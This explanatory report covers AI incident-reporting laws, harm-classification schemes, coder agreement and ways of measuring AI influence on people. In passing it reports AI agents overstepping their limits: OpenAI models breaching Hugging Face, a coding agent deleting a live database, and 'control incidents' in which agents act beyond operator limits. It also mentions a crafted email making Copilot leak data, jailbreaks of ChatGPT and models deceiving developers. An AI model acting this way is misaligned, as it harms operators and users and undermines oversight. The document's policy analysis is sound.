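Several laws now oblige companies to report some incidents. They differ mainly in what triggers a report.

| Rule | Who reports | Trigger | Deadline | Who receives it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Developers of the most capable general-purpose models | Serious incident | Without undue delay | The EU's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities |
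| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Providers of high-risk systems | Serious incident | 15 days after learning of it; 10 for a death, 2 for critical infrastructure | National market surveillance authorities |
| California, SB 53 | Developers of frontier models | Critical safety incident | 15 days after discovery; 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | State Office of Emergency Services; for imminent danger, a suitable authority such as the police |
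| New York, RAISE Act | Frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million | Critical safety incident | 72 hours | DIGIT, a new state agency |
| US federal guidance, October 2026 | Organisations that train or test highly capable agents | Control incident or near miss | None that binds | Affected parties, federal agencies and the public |

The AI Act defines a *serious incident* as one that leads, directly or indirectly, to death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. Article 55 has applied since August 2025. *EU AI Act Gives Deployers 16-Month Compliance Reprieve* (Mills, 2026) reports that the AI Office's power to enforce the rules for general-purpose models began on 2 August 2026, while most high-risk systems now have until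 2 December 2027 to comply. Article 73 depends on which systems count as high-risk, so it will have little practical effect before then. *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (Raposo, 2026) argues that the postponement only gives Brussels more time. Meanwhile, the European Commission is asking questions under the rules it already has. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that in November the Commission approached OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents.

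California's threshold is much higher. Under SB 53, a *critical safety incident* includes a death or injury after someone steals a model or its developer loses control of it, or harm from a *catastrophic risk*. The law defines a catastrophic risk as a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over a billion dollars in damage. A model that deceives its developer in a way that makes such a catastrophe materially more likely also counts. New York's law takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to *New York RAISE Act* (The Paypers, 2026). A similar Illinois law, SB 315, takes effect the same day. It adds a requirement that large frontier developers undergo an independent audit every year from 2028, according to *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (Morrison Foerster, 2026).

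In the summer of 2026, OpenAI's models breached Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. California officials found that the incident fell below the state's threshold for mandatory reporting, according to *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a September 2026 GovAI policy brief by Zaheed Kara. OpenAI did notify EU authorities, but EU law does not require an independent investigation or routine sharing of the lessons with other developers.

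The federal guidance covers the widest range of events but is the least binding. NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026) sets out ten voluntary practices, from limiting what an agent can access to notifying government and informing the public. It introduces the term *control incident* for an event in which an AI agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed and that break the limits its operator set. A *control near miss* is an event that presented a foreseeable or imminent risk of a control incident. Neither definition requires harm to an outsider. The practices also include preserving evidence, which is very important for any later investigation of the cause.

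Hoefer notes that the visa applications fit this definition well. The police tip is a less clear case, because Anthropic had told the model to carry out tasks on random pages, which could include filling in a form. A few days before the guidance appeared, a White House task force said that developers "must immediately disclose" incidents, and it has since put an official in charge of designing the process. For now, companies are not legally required to follow the guidance.

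### Influence below every threshold

All of these rules grew out of concern about physical harm, security or loss of control, and it shows when one applies them to social influence. The following would normally trigger no report at all:

- A chatbot recommends two parties far more often than the others.
- A model flatters its users or makes them emotionally dependent, but nobody can document a death or serious injury.
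- A propagandist uses a model to write false posts. The guidance excludes this because the model did as it was told, and the state laws exclude it because nobody died.
- Millions of people get their news from chatbots whose answers lean the same way.
- Officials defer to a system's poor advice without breaching anyone's legal rights.

The EU's reference to fundamental rights is the most likely basis for requiring reports of biased voting advice. A lawyer could argue that such advice infringes the right to free elections, but would have to identify an obligation that the company breached and show that the AI system led to the breach. The AI Act also lists systems *intended* to influence elections or voting behaviour as high-risk. General chatbots that end up giving voting advice probably fall outside this category, since nobody built them for that purpose. Mills notes that deployers who repurpose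 a system for a high-risk use take on the duties of a provider, so a firm that turned a chatbot into a dedicated voting adviser could take on those duties.

The Digital Services Act, a separate EU law, addresses the problem more directly. It requires the largest online platforms and search engines to assess each year how they affect elections and public debate. But these assessments cover risk in general and may not include the particular case an investigator is looking for.

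New York's law also leaves a gap in who must report. Matias and Zhang object that it identifies dangerous models by the money and computation used to train them, and so misses what an agent can do once someone gives it tools and autonomy. The developer of an open model, which anyone can download, also can't observe how people use it. Matias and Zhang therefore want reports from the whole supply chain, including the organisations that deploy the models. This would help with influence in particular, because a political consultancy running a downloaded model may be the only organisation that knows about its campaign.

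### Why companies avoid writing things down

The fear of lawsuits that McGregor describes arises because a plaintiff must establish a harm to win damages, and a court can order the company to hand over its incident records. A frank account of what failed and why is the most useful record, but it also creates the greatest legal risk for the company. Companies therefore collect what McGregor calls "incident analogues", such as user complaints and bug reports, which contain some of the same information without using the word *harm*.

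A verdict in March 2026 strengthened this fear. A jury found Meta and Google liable in a trial over social media addiction and ordered them to pay damages. The parties to about 2,000 other lawsuits were waiting for the outcome. The verdict suggests that courts may treat software that influences people's behaviour in this way as a defective product.

McGregor advises companies to collect incidents internally and have their lawyers turn them into engineering requirements. This might well make a company's own products safer, but other developers and the public would learn nothing from it. McGregor advises governments to start with security incidents, for which reporting channels and political support already exist. That is realistic, but it leaves cases of influence until last.

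Liability also gives companies a reason to prevent harm, since they may have to pay damages, and lawsuits bring out documents that nobody would have volunteered. Liability did not stop Anthropic from publishing its reports in 2026, but the incidents in them had caused little damage and so produced few potential plaintiffs. A company would risk far more by publishing an equally frank account of the conversations that preceded a user's death.

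### What companies tell investors

US law already requires companies registered with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the financial regulator, to disclose *material* risks, including those from AI, in public filings. A risk is material if a reasonable investor would consider it important, and companies can be liable for misleading statements. *Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026) tested whether these filings cover the harms that AI systems actually cause.

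The researchers gathered 9,001 incidents from the AIID, AIAAIC and the OECD's monitor, along with 18,229 filings by 328 companies that had built or deployed the systems involved. They used language models to sort the incidents and the relevant passages of the filings into the same 24 types of risk, and human coders checked samples. For 1,901 incidents, the researchers had filings from before and after the event and could see whether the company had disclosed that type of risk.

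In half of the 1,901 cases, the company had not disclosed the type of risk in its filings either before or after the incident. Filings covered the risk types of 67% of system failures, such as errors and security flaws, but only 2% of what the researchers call social system harms, which include damage to public information, democratic processes and the distribution of power. In November 2024, for example, Google's Gemini told a student to die, and changes to Google's search algorithms cut traffic to independent Turkish news sites by 60–80%. Alphabet, Google's parent company, had disclosed the type of risk behind the chatbot's answer, but neither filing included the type behind the loss of traffic.

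If anything, these figures overstate how much the companies disclose. A filing only has to mention the right type of risk to count as a match, and nearly half of the valid matches rested on a general sentence about the company's AI as a whole. Only 1% of incidents led a company to revise its text with that incident in mind, and the companies themselves reported fewer than 2% of incidents. An earlier study by Chincholikar and Chawla, cited by Allmendinger and colleagues, also found that filings after an incident rarely mention it specifically.

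The filings are legally required in order to protect investors. When an AI system weakens a country's news media, no single victim is likely to make the company pay for it, so the harm never becomes a financial risk. In *Governing AI Through SEC Disclosure*, Strauss, O'Reilly and colleagues (2025) propose that the SEC specify which AI incidents count as material, on the model of its 2023 rule for cyberattacks. Their examples include systematic model failures and major outages. Clearer guidance would probably improve reporting of such incidents, but most of the gap in reporting on social influence would remain, because the test of materiality would still apply. Guidance could also lead to boilerplate. Allmendinger and colleagues cite research on cybersecurity disclosures, which became a poorer guide to later breaches after SEC guidance in 2011 led companies to list the risk regardless of their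 exposure.

### Confidential reports and public ones

Kevin Wei and Lennart Heim studied reporting systems in nine American industries, including aviation, nuclear power and medicine. In *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, they describe such systems by seven choices, and the one that shapes the rest is whether the system exists for learning or for accountability. Few systems manage both, because the two goals need opposite rules. People will not volunteer their mistakes to an agency that can fine them for it. One solution is to build two channels. For cases of influence, they might look like this:

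| Choice | Channel for learning | Channel for accountability |
|---|---|---|
| Policy goal | Preventing a repeat | Holding someone responsible |
| Who reports to whom | Employees and companies, to a body without power to punish | Users, victims and companies, to a regulator |
| Type of incident | Safety, rights and security | Safety and rights |
| How far the risk has developed | Hazards and near misses as well as harm | Mainly harm |
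| Enforcement | Voluntary | Mandatory |
| Reporter's identity | Confidential or anonymous | Known to the regulator |
| What follows | Shared lessons | Audit, disclosure or penalties |

The US aviation regulator alone runs at least eight voluntary reporting programmes for different groups, such as pilots, technicians and air traffic controllers. Wei and Heim mention an estimate that 91% of collisions between wildlife and commercial aircraft reach the regulator's systems. Most of these reports came through one central channel, but at least ten others also supplied some. An equivalent system for AI would need reports from content moderators, customer support staff, teachers and election officials, who each see a different part of the problem.

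The GovAI brief recommends seven changes to the present laws:

1. Include near misses in mandatory reporting.
2. Cover incidents during training, testing and internal use.
3. Require independent investigation of sufficiently serious incidents and near misses.
4. Make it easier to trace an agent's actions to whoever is responsible.
5. Specify which data developers must preserve.
6. Try out safe harbours for early and candid reports.
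7. Make developers plan their repairs, check that they carry them out and pass the lessons on to the rest of the industry.

Of the seven measures, the duty to preserve data would help most with cases of influence, since a bias may be discovered only after the company has replaced the model and deleted the logs. The duty would have to respect privacy, because political conversations are among the most sensitive that people have with a chatbot. Better tracing would help with networks of fake accounts. But none of the seven measures would change which kinds of harm count, so slow influence would still not be covered unless legislators also lowered the threshold or included more kinds of harm.

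A *safe harbour* protects a company from some legal consequences of what it reports. *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* suggested one for frontier developers in 2024, together with a kind of bond that they would pay in advance and get back as they took part in good faith. A safe harbour would be unfair if reporting a harm removed liability for it, because a company could then avoid compensating victims. A narrower rule would stop plaintiffs from using the report as evidence but leave them free to prove the same facts from logs and witnesses. The American system for confidential aviation reports, which NASA runs instead of the regulator, has similar limits. Pilots who report an unintentional violation within ten days can avoid a penalty, but the protection does not cover accidents or crimes.

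A company's report also contains only what the company looked for and chose to disclose. Independent investigation addresses this weakness. Johnson (2026), in *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems*, reports that critics think Anthropic and OpenAI rely too heavily on a small group of non-profits and research organisations, such as METR, to test their models and respond to incidents. An investigator who needs the company's permission to see the logs, and wants to be invited back, has a conflict of interest even with the best intentions. Matias and Zhang want strong standards for documenting such conflicts. A public body with the legal power to demand records would be better placed to investigate, though it would need staff who understand both the models and the people using them.

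Some evidence suggests that publicity itself changes behaviour. Allmendinger and colleagues cite two examples: injuries in American mines fell after operators had to include their safety records in financial filings, and AI companies reduced the gaps in their systems' error rates after an independent audit published them. In both cases the harms could be counted and compared between companies, so a vague duty to disclose "influence" may have less effect.

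The basic facts of a case should be made public promptly: which system was involved, when, roughly how many people it reached and what the company has changed. A confidential report does not help the people whom the system has already influenced. Voters who followed a chatbot's slanted advice, for example, can reconsider only if someone tells them before the election. The engineers' account of what went wrong can stay confidential for longer, provided that an outside investigator can read it, because a detailed description of a successful propaganda technique can serve as instructions, and employees will say less if they expect their words to be published.

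## Classifying cases so that they can be compared

A newspaper, a court and a company will describe the same kind of event in different words. To compare their accounts, someone must first reduce each one to answers from a common list. A *category scheme*, or taxonomy, is a set of questions, or *fields*, with a definition for every permitted answer. A *coder*, who may be a person or a language model, reads the record of a case and picks the answers. Researchers can then retrieve similar cases, count them and compare groups.

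How cases are grouped depends on the questions used to classify them. In one case, translation software turned "good morning" into "attack them", which led to a wrongful arrest. A scheme based on harm groups this case with other wrongful arrests, such as those that followed faulty face recognition, while a scheme based on causes groups it with other translation errors, whatever they led to. A civil rights lawyer wants the first group, and an engineer who builds translation software wants the second. Nobody can work out one grouping from the other, because a mistake can lead to many kinds of harm, each of which can also follow from other mistakes.

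### The main schemes and their fields

The most detailed harm-based scheme comes from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). CSET's *Adding Structure to AI Harm* (2023) separates tangible harm, such as injury or financial loss, from intangible harm, such as discrimination. According to the AI Incident Database's *CSETv1 Charts* page, a case counts as AI harm only if it has four elements: an entity that experienced harm, a harmful event or issue, an AI system, and a direct link between the harm and the system's behaviour.

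The version for the AIID has 70 fields, including the sector, the date, the number of deaths and injuries, whether the case involved misinformation or hate speech, whether it violated civil rights or democratic norms, and how closely a person supervised the system. Two annotators coded each incident independently. CSET covered nearly 300 incidents between June 2022 and June 2024 and then stopped, so most of the AIID's entries have no CSET codes.

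The Goals, Methods and Failures (GMF) scheme classifies incidents by cause. Pittaras and McGregor (2022), in *A taxonomic system for failure cause analysis of open source AI incidents*, link three lists covering the system's goal, the methods used to build it and the technical reasons it failed. News reports usually reveal only the goal, so coders look up earlier incidents with the same goal and use expert knowledge to infer the likely technology, and from that the likely failure. They mark each label as "known" or "potential" and attach it to the passage that supports it. In the first 41 incidents, 51% of the labels were potential, and the average incident had 3.8 technical failure causes.

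Marking guesses as guesses is a good practice that other schemes could copy. But coders use earlier labels to infer new ones, so a wrong early label can cause errors in later ones. The lists also cover only technical causes, so in the translation case they leave out the police officers who acted on the text.

MIT's scheme is much shorter. Its *causal taxonomy* records the *entity* that mainly caused the harm (AI, human or other), the *intent* and the *timing* (before or after deployment). Its *domain taxonomy* sorts cases into seven domains, such as misinformation and malicious use. The AI Incident Database's *MIT* page lists 23 subdomains, and a language model assigned the labels there.

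The OECD's reporting form has 29 criteria, which Perset and colleagues selected from 88 in four existing resources. Only seven are compulsory: a title, a description, the system's relation to the incident, the submitter's details, supporting material, the severity of the harm and the type of harm. The date, the country and the name of the AI system are optional. Leaving these optional makes it easier for an ordinary user to file a report, but it may also make it impossible to match two reports about the same chatbot.

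The newest scheme covers *agents*, AI systems that act through tools instead of only producing text. *The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026) catalogues 487 records disclosed from 2022 to early September 2026. It separates *realised harm*, where a real party suffered a consequence, from *demonstrated capability*. For example, in July 2025 a coding agent reportedly deleted a company's live database, which is realised harm. In June 2025, researchers showed that a crafted email could make Microsoft 365 Copilot leak data. The registry counts this as demonstrated capability because nobody documented a customer who lost data.

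Kumar and colleagues also record the AI system's causal role. The agent acted in 380 records, the system was the target of an attack or leak in 69, and a person acted on its output in 36. In the remaining two, someone only elicited a response. Both distinctions would suit influence cases, where investigators often need to separate an attempt from an effect and a model's answer from what a person did with it. But the registry excludes deepfakes and audits of biased output, so it could not include a fake campaign video or the Dutch voting advice.

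### Intended and unintended routes to harm

CSET later produced a second scheme that describes how harm comes about. In *The Mechanisms of AI Harm*, Hoffmann (2025) derived six mechanisms from more than 200 coded incidents and then tested them on a random sample of 200. Several of the examples involve influence.

| Mechanism | Intended? | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Harm by design | Yes, by the developer | Online marketplaces allegedly adjusted their search rankings to favour their own products |
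| Misuse | Yes, by the user | Trolls reported minority creators' TikTok videos until moderation software removed them |
| Attack on an AI system | Yes, by the attacker | Users wrote prompts that got around ChatGPT's safeguards |
| AI failure | No | A risk score wrongly rated black defendants as high-risk almost twice as often as white ones |
| Failure of human oversight | No | Reviewers rejected thousands of English tests after software had flagged 97% of them as suspicious, and Britain cancelled visas |
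| Integration harm | No | Amazon's search ranked products with vaccine misinformation above accurate ones |

Integration harm is the most useful category for social influence. Amazon's search, for example, promoted popular and relevant products as its engineers intended, and nobody attacked or misused it. Someone classifying this case who looked only for errors or culprits would find nothing to record.

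AI failures were the largest group in the sample, with 89 incidents. In another 48, Hoffmann could not tell harm by design from misuse, because outsiders did not know whether someone had built a model to cause the harm or abused an existing one. Hoffmann also acknowledges that intent is a matter of degree, with negligence and recklessness in the middle, and treats cases as unintended unless there is evidence to the contrary. This is fair to the companies, but it makes them look more innocent in the data the less they disclose. If a company knows that its recommender system spreads false rumours and keeps it running because people stay longer, coders will still class the case as unintended unless the company's internal messages come out.

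### One case under two schemes

In 2017, antisemitic groups online attached the label "Jewish baby stroller" to pictures of portable ovens on wheels. Google's image search matched the words in a query with the words next to a picture. Since no stroller of that name exists, the ovens were the only matches and appeared at the top of the results. The case is incident 1057 in the AIID.

The table gives a defensible coding under CSET's harm taxonomy and MIT's two taxonomies. The CSET definitions come from the AI Incident Database's *CSETv1_Annotator-1* page. The table omits CSET's fields for locations, physical equipment and tests because they do not apply.

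| Subject | CSET | MIT |
|---|---|---|
| Role of the AI system | Direct link: a different ranking might have prevented the harm | Main cause: human |
| Intent | No: Google did not build or deploy the search to do harm | Intentional |
| Setting | Information and communication; no human oversight at the time | After deployment |
| Type of harm | No tangible harm; intangible harm involving hate speech | Influence at scale (4.1) or exposure to toxic content (1.2) |
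| Rights and services | No effect on public services; discrimination unclear | No field |
| Victims | No specific person, but a definable group, Jewish people | No field |
| Deaths and injuries | 0 and 0 | No field |
| People who saw the pictures | No field | No field |
| Changes in belief | No field | No field |

The two schemes give different answers on intent. CSET's field records whether someone developed or deployed the system to do harm, and Google did not. MIT's definition covers any expected outcome of pursuing a goal, and the groups had a goal. Both answers are correct, but a researcher who filters for intentional cases will find this one in MIT's data and miss it in CSET's. Hoffmann, writing for CSET two years after its first framework, classes the case as misuse and therefore as intentional, which matches MIT's answer on intent.

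MIT's coder also has to choose a single subdomain. The ovens could be grouped with state propaganda campaigns under 4.1 or with chatbots that insult their users under 1.2. CSET avoids this choice by having coders answer a separate question about each kind of harm, which makes its form much longer.

### What the schemes record poorly

The last two rows of the table matter most for influence, and both schemes leave them empty. CSET's coders count deaths and injuries, but must record zero for both unless the harm is physical. A campaign that persuaded a million people would therefore get the same figures as one that persuaded nobody. CSET left the severity and spread of harm to later versions of its framework.

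Six questions would cover most of what an investigator needs to know about an influence case. The table shows the closest existing field for each and how a coder might answer the question for the Dutch chatbots.

| Question | Closest existing field | Dutch voting advice |
|---|---|---|
| Who sought the influence? | MIT's entity and intent, which do not identify anyone | Nobody, as far as anyone knows |
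| Through which channel? | OECD: the system's task, such as chatbot or recommender | Private conversations |
| On whom? | OECD: affected stakeholders, such as "general public" | Voters who asked for advice |
| How many did it reach? | OECD: breadth of deployment; number of people affected (both optional) | Unknown |
| Did anything change? | Agent Incident Registry: realised harm | Untested |
| Can it be reversed? | Agent Incident Registry: reversibility, with too little data to analyse | Only before the vote |

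The OECD's "number of affected stakeholders" comes closest to measuring reach, but it mixes people who saw something with people who were harmed by it. Breadth of deployment describes the whole product, so a chatbot with users in every country has "widespread deployment" even if only three people asked it about an election.

Reversibility is easy to overlook. Deleting a false post does not undo the beliefs readers formed from it or the votes they cast because of it, so a coder should record separately whether someone stopped the influence and whether someone reversed its effects.

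Disinformation researchers have schemes that fit these questions better. EU DisinfoLab's *Decoding disinformation impact frameworks and indicators* compares several, including the ABCDE framework, whose letters stand for actor, behaviour, content, degree and effect. A team could add those five fields to one of the AI schemes with little extra work. The fields suit deliberate campaigns best, because a biased chatbot has no actor running a campaign.

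MIT has partly addressed the problem by adding *epistemic harm*, or harm to what people know, to the severity ratings in its *AI Incident Tracker*. The tracker now has 13 harm categories, each with five severity levels from negligible to catastrophic. But it rates incidents individually, so it does not capture harm that builds up over many small ones, such as the effect of a slight slant in a chatbot's answers.

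### The Breakout Scale

The best-known measure of spread comes from research on propaganda. Outsiders rarely know what an influence operation is trying to achieve, so they can't easily tell whether it succeeded. Nimmo (2020), in *The Breakout Scale*, proposed comparing operations by what anyone can observe instead: how far their content travels beyond the place where it started. The scale has six categories:

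1. The content stays in one community on one platform.
2. It reaches several communities on one platform, or one community on several platforms.
3. It reaches several communities on several platforms.
4. Mainstream media repeat it.
5. Celebrities, politicians or other prominent people amplify it.
6. It leads to a policy response or another concrete action, or includes a call for violence.

OpenAI used this scale in 2024 to rate five covert campaigns it had exposed. A propaganda network with no readers outside its own fake accounts would be in category one, even if it had published thousands of posts. The scale is therefore a good defence against exaggeration, including by the companies and researchers who expose such networks.

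The Breakout Scale is convenient because analysts can apply it without measuring any change in the behaviour of the people targeted, as Brookings' *Ben Nimmo on influence operations and the Breakout Scale* explains. For the same reason, it cannot show that anyone changed their mind. *Towards A New Toolkit for Measuring AI-Enabled Influence Operations* adds that the scale works for operations that need to go viral but is limited for those that don't. A forged message to a minister, for example, may need only one reader. A chatbot that persuades people in thousands of separate private conversations leaves no trail of shared posts, so an analyst looking for one would conclude that very little had happened. The scale is therefore a useful extra field for public campaigns but a poor one for influence by chatbots.

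### Whether two coders agree

If two careful people put the same case in different categories, a count of those categories partly measures who did the coding. The usual check is to have both code the same cases separately and compare the results. Raw agreement is misleading, because two people who guessed would also agree some of the time. *Cohen's kappa* corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

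Suppose two coders decide whether each of 100 cases was intentional, and each answers "yes" for half of them. If they guessed at that rate, they would agree on about 50 cases. If they agree on 80, kappa is (0.8 − 0.5) ÷ (1 − 0.5), or 0.6, which is 60% of the possible improvement over chance. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means no better than chance, and a negative value means worse than chance.

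Correcting for chance agreement matters most when nearly every case gets the same answer. The AIID's page on the MIT scheme lists 958 of 988 incidents as occurring after deployment. Two coders who each picked that answer at random 97% of the time would agree on about 94% of cases. If they agreed on 96%, kappa would be only about 0.3. A few disagreements can change kappa a lot in such a field, so it is best to report raw agreement as well.

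For ordered answers, such as levels of severity, a weighted kappa counts a disagreement between 1 and 4 as more serious than one between 2 and 3. In the pilot by the MIT AI Risk Initiative, the two reviewers reached a weighted kappa of 0.31 on severity, which is in the "fair" band (0.21 to 0.40). On the level of risk under the EU AI Act, they reached 0.56, or "moderate". Agreement of 0.31 is weaker than the word "fair" suggests, so a chart of rising severity based on one such reviewer's ratings would deserve little trust.

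*AI Harmonics* (Vei, Giudici and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier research which found that the AIID's curators often gave the same incident different severity ratings because the reports were incomplete. It recommends ranking harms by severity instead of giving them exact scores. This avoids false precision, but coders still have to agree on the order.

To test whether two readers agree, each has to label the cases without seeing the other's labels. At the Agent Incident Registry, one curator made or settled the initial labels, and another person checked all 487 records with those labels in view. This catches slips, but people tend to accept a label that is already there, so Kumar and colleagues rightly report no agreement statistic.

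### Language models as coders

Language models now do much of the slow work of reading thousands of reports. In *The AI Model Risk Catalog*, Rao, Šćepanović and colleagues (2025) used GPT-4o to sort the risks in MIT's repository into the seven domains and compared the results with human labels. The two matched 83% of the time. The mismatches were concentrated among risks that GPT-4o labelled as malicious use (32 risks), misinformation (26) or system failures (22). After examining these, the researchers concluded that many were not really errors, because the categories overlap.

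That result is reassuring about the model but raises a concern about the classification scheme. The same three domains contain about two thirds of the AIID incidents (653 of 988), and most influence cases belong in one of them. A fake video in which a candidate asks for donations could be disinformation (4.1) or fraud (4.3). If a chatbot that wasn't built to deceive later repeats the video's claims, that is false information (3.1). When a model has to assign each case to a single category, its labels may be consistent and still hide this overlap.

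The MIT pilot compared eight models with the two reviewers. On the EU AI Act's risk levels, four models initially scored below chance. The researchers then had Claude Opus 4.6 read the models' explanations and propose five clarifications to the instructions. With all five added, Opus 4.6 matched or exceeded the agreement between the two reviewers on all five taxonomies. Unclear definitions therefore caused much of the problem, and clearer ones would probably help human coders too.

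The result is less impressive than it sounds because the researchers tested the improved instructions on the same ten incidents they had used to improve them. They also compared the model with the reviewers' joint verdict, an easier target because discussion had probably removed some of the slips that lowered the reviewers' agreement with each other. The researchers plan a larger study in which they will hold back some incidents for testing.

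Running a model several times on the same case is an easy extra check of its consistency. Opus 4.6 gave the same answer 94% of the time, and the smaller Haiku 4.5 only 69%. Rao and colleagues ran GPT-4o three times and kept only the categories that appeared at least twice. But a model can give the same wrong answer every time, so a team should still have two people code a random sample by hand, plus extra cases from the categories that overlap.

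### How vague categories show up in the data

Totals can reveal some faults in a classification scheme before anyone checks individual cases. For example, almost every case in the AIID gets the same answer in MIT's timing field because the database collects harm from systems in use. The field is therefore little help in distinguishing cases.

An odd combination of answers can also reveal a problem. In the AIID's data, the model labelled 416 incidents as intentional but only 289 as caused mainly by a human or "other". At least 127 incidents must therefore be labelled as both intentional and caused mainly by AI. Most of these probably arise because the definition of intent does not specify whose intent counts, though a few may involve an AI system that pursued its own goal. Separate fields for the developer's, the deployer's and the user's intent would fix this.

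Nearly empty categories are hard to interpret. Of the 109 incidents under misinformation, 105 are in the subdomain for false or misleading information. That leaves about four for "pollution of information ecosystem and loss of consensus reality", the subdomain closest to slow social influence. Such harm may be rare, but journalists also seldom report it as an event. The definition is also narrow, since it requires highly personalised misinformation that creates filter bubbles. The low count is therefore not evidence that AI systems leave public debate unharmed.

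An "other" category fills up when the scheme lacks an option that coders need. In the Agent Incident Registry, 113 of the 487 records list "other" as the way the incident began. Some fields also require facts that public sources don't contain. The registry's field for the agent's access to tools is "unknown" in every record.

Influence researchers could copy how Kumar and colleagues handle doubtful labels. They flagged 113 records in which the causal role was debatable and recalculated their results with those records left out or reassigned. Among the records in which the agent acted, the share with realised harm was 33% as coded and 32% without the disputed records. Reassigning the disputed records to move the result as far as possible in each direction gave a range of 27% to 42%. A single percentage would not have shown how much the result depends on the coders' judgment.

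## Testing whether an AI system changed what people think or do

A coder can label a case as influence without knowing whether anyone changed their mind. To show that an AI system had an effect, an investigator has to establish four things:

1. **Production:** the system wrote or selected the content.
2. **Exposure:** people saw it.
3. **Change:** those people later thought or acted differently.
4. **Cause:** they would not have done so without the system.

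Each is harder to prove than the one above it, and most public evidence shows only production or exposure. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) describes how, in May 2025, the chatbot Grok began to insert claims of a "white genocide" in South Africa into conversations about baseball and sinus treatments. A user's screenshot could prove that Grok had made such a claim and that at least one person had read it. Proving that users' beliefs had changed would have required surveying the same users before and after. Even if more of them believed the claim afterwards, they might have picked it up from other people who were repeating it at the time. Developers' reports on propaganda campaigns also lack evidence that the campaigns changed what people thought or did.

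### AI-made advertising in the 2026 midterms

The US midterm elections of November 2026 produced plenty of evidence that campaigns were using AI but very little about whether it worked. The Wesleyan Media Project, a university group that tracks political advertising, started counting AI-made ads during the campaign. Its late-May report, *Cycle-to-date Total Approaches $2 Billion* (2026), put spending on them at $19.7 million or more. By early September the group had found 164 ads and just under $80 million in spending (Wesleyan Media Project, *At Least $80 Million Spent on AI Ads This Cycle*, 2026). In mid-October, *Political Advertisers Have Spent At Least $137 Million on AI-Generated Ads* (Greenwood, 2026) reported 220 ads. After the election, *Political campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads in the 2026 midterms* (Deck, 2026) gave a spending total from the journalism institute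 Poynter that was more than 3,000 times the figure for 2024.

These are minimum figures. Wesleyan's staff found the ads by following news reports, searching for AI disclaimers and looking for artificial images in ads they were already tracking. They could easily miss an ad in which AI drew only the background, and 69% of the ads they found had no disclaimer. They were also adding ads almost daily, so part of the growth comes from longer searching. The comparison with 2024 is even weaker, because it assumes that someone searched the older ads just as thoroughly.

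The sums also look small beside total spending on campaign advertising. Dale Leal (2026), in *Political ads made with AI break into the midterms campaign*, cites an estimate of more than $10 billion for that total, which would put the AI-made share below 2%. Most of the money spent on AI-made ads bought airtime, which the campaigns might have filled with ordinary ads if AI had not existed.

One of the ads came from the campaign of Ken Paxton, the Republican candidate for the Senate in Texas. It shows a lifelike copy of the Democrat James Talarico sitting at a desk and rewriting the Book of Genesis so that God is nonbinary. Talarico had made the quoted remarks, but the scene was invented, and a notice about AI appears after 20 seconds. A researcher could test what AI added by showing this ad to some randomly chosen Texans and a conventional ad with the same quotations to others, then asking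 both groups about Talarico. If the second group saw no ad, the result would mix the effect of AI with the effect of attacking him.

Election results can't replace such a test. Campaigns spend most where the race is close, and about 90% of the AI-made ads came from Republican-affiliated groups. A swing in the vote in places where many of these ads ran could therefore have several causes.

A field report from Harvard's Ash Center, quoted in *Is AI a moderating our information landscape?* (Kotran, 2026), found "no standout stories" of deepfakes significantly misleading a group of voters as of late October. Journalists had spent months looking for such a story, so a large deception would probably have come out, but a fake that misled a few thousand people in one district might not have. *What We Now Know About AI and Elections* (Bode and Groome, 2026), an account of a meeting of researchers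 just before the vote, still lists the technology's effectiveness among the open questions. Earlier research suggests that any effects would be small. In 59 experiments cited by Velez and colleagues, political ads had small effects regardless of the message or who sent it.

### Auditing a system from outside

An *audit* is a systematic test of what a deployed system does, often done by sending it inputs and recording the outputs. The Dutch data protection authority's comparison of chatbots was an audit. Auditors usually don't need the company's permission or any human participants, so an audit is a cheap way to show what a system produces.

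In *The Wisdom of the Loudest*, Goyal, Wang and Chandrasekharan (2026) audited Reddit Answers, a search feature that writes a single answer from discussions on the forum site Reddit. People seeking advice there about illness, debt or marriage have traditionally read a string of replies that disagree with each other. The researchers wanted to know which of those replies the feature includes in its answer.

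The researchers collected a year of posts from 20 advice communities, ten large and ten small. The feature refused about 75% of full-length posts, so they used a language model to shorten the posts into 10,000 questions like those people type into a search box. They submitted each question three times. They then downloaded the threads behind the answers, which contained 14.68 million comments, and compared the comments the feature had quoted with those it had not.

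Reddit Answers strongly favoured comments that were already prominent. It was more likely to select formal, directive comments than accounts of personal experience, and it removed many uses of "I" when it rewrote them. A reply such as "I quit without another job and regretted it for a year" would probably not be selected, and if it was, it might reach the reader as general advice about quitting. The answers also combined comments from communities with different norms.

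The same question often produced different answers, mainly because the feature had retrieved different posts. Anyone who audits a chatbot has to allow for this. Suppose a chatbot recommends a certain party in half of its answers. An auditor who collects 100 independent answers will usually measure a share between 40% and 60%, or between 47% and 53% with 1,000 answers. Two chatbots that recommend the party equally often can therefore look quite different in a small test. Asking one question 1,000 times gives a precise result for that question only.

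The audit has limits that more repetition wouldn't remove. The questions came from posts written for other people, and users may ask a search box different things. Some of the questions also didn't come from genuine requests for advice or information. In a sample of the posts the model had kept, one human reviewer judged 84% to be genuine requests and another judged 88%. Reddit can also change the feature at any time. The main limit is that the audit involved no readers. Goyal and colleagues cite research in which AI summaries of online discussions changed people's impression of what the majority thought. That makes an effect plausible here, but the audit did not test for one.

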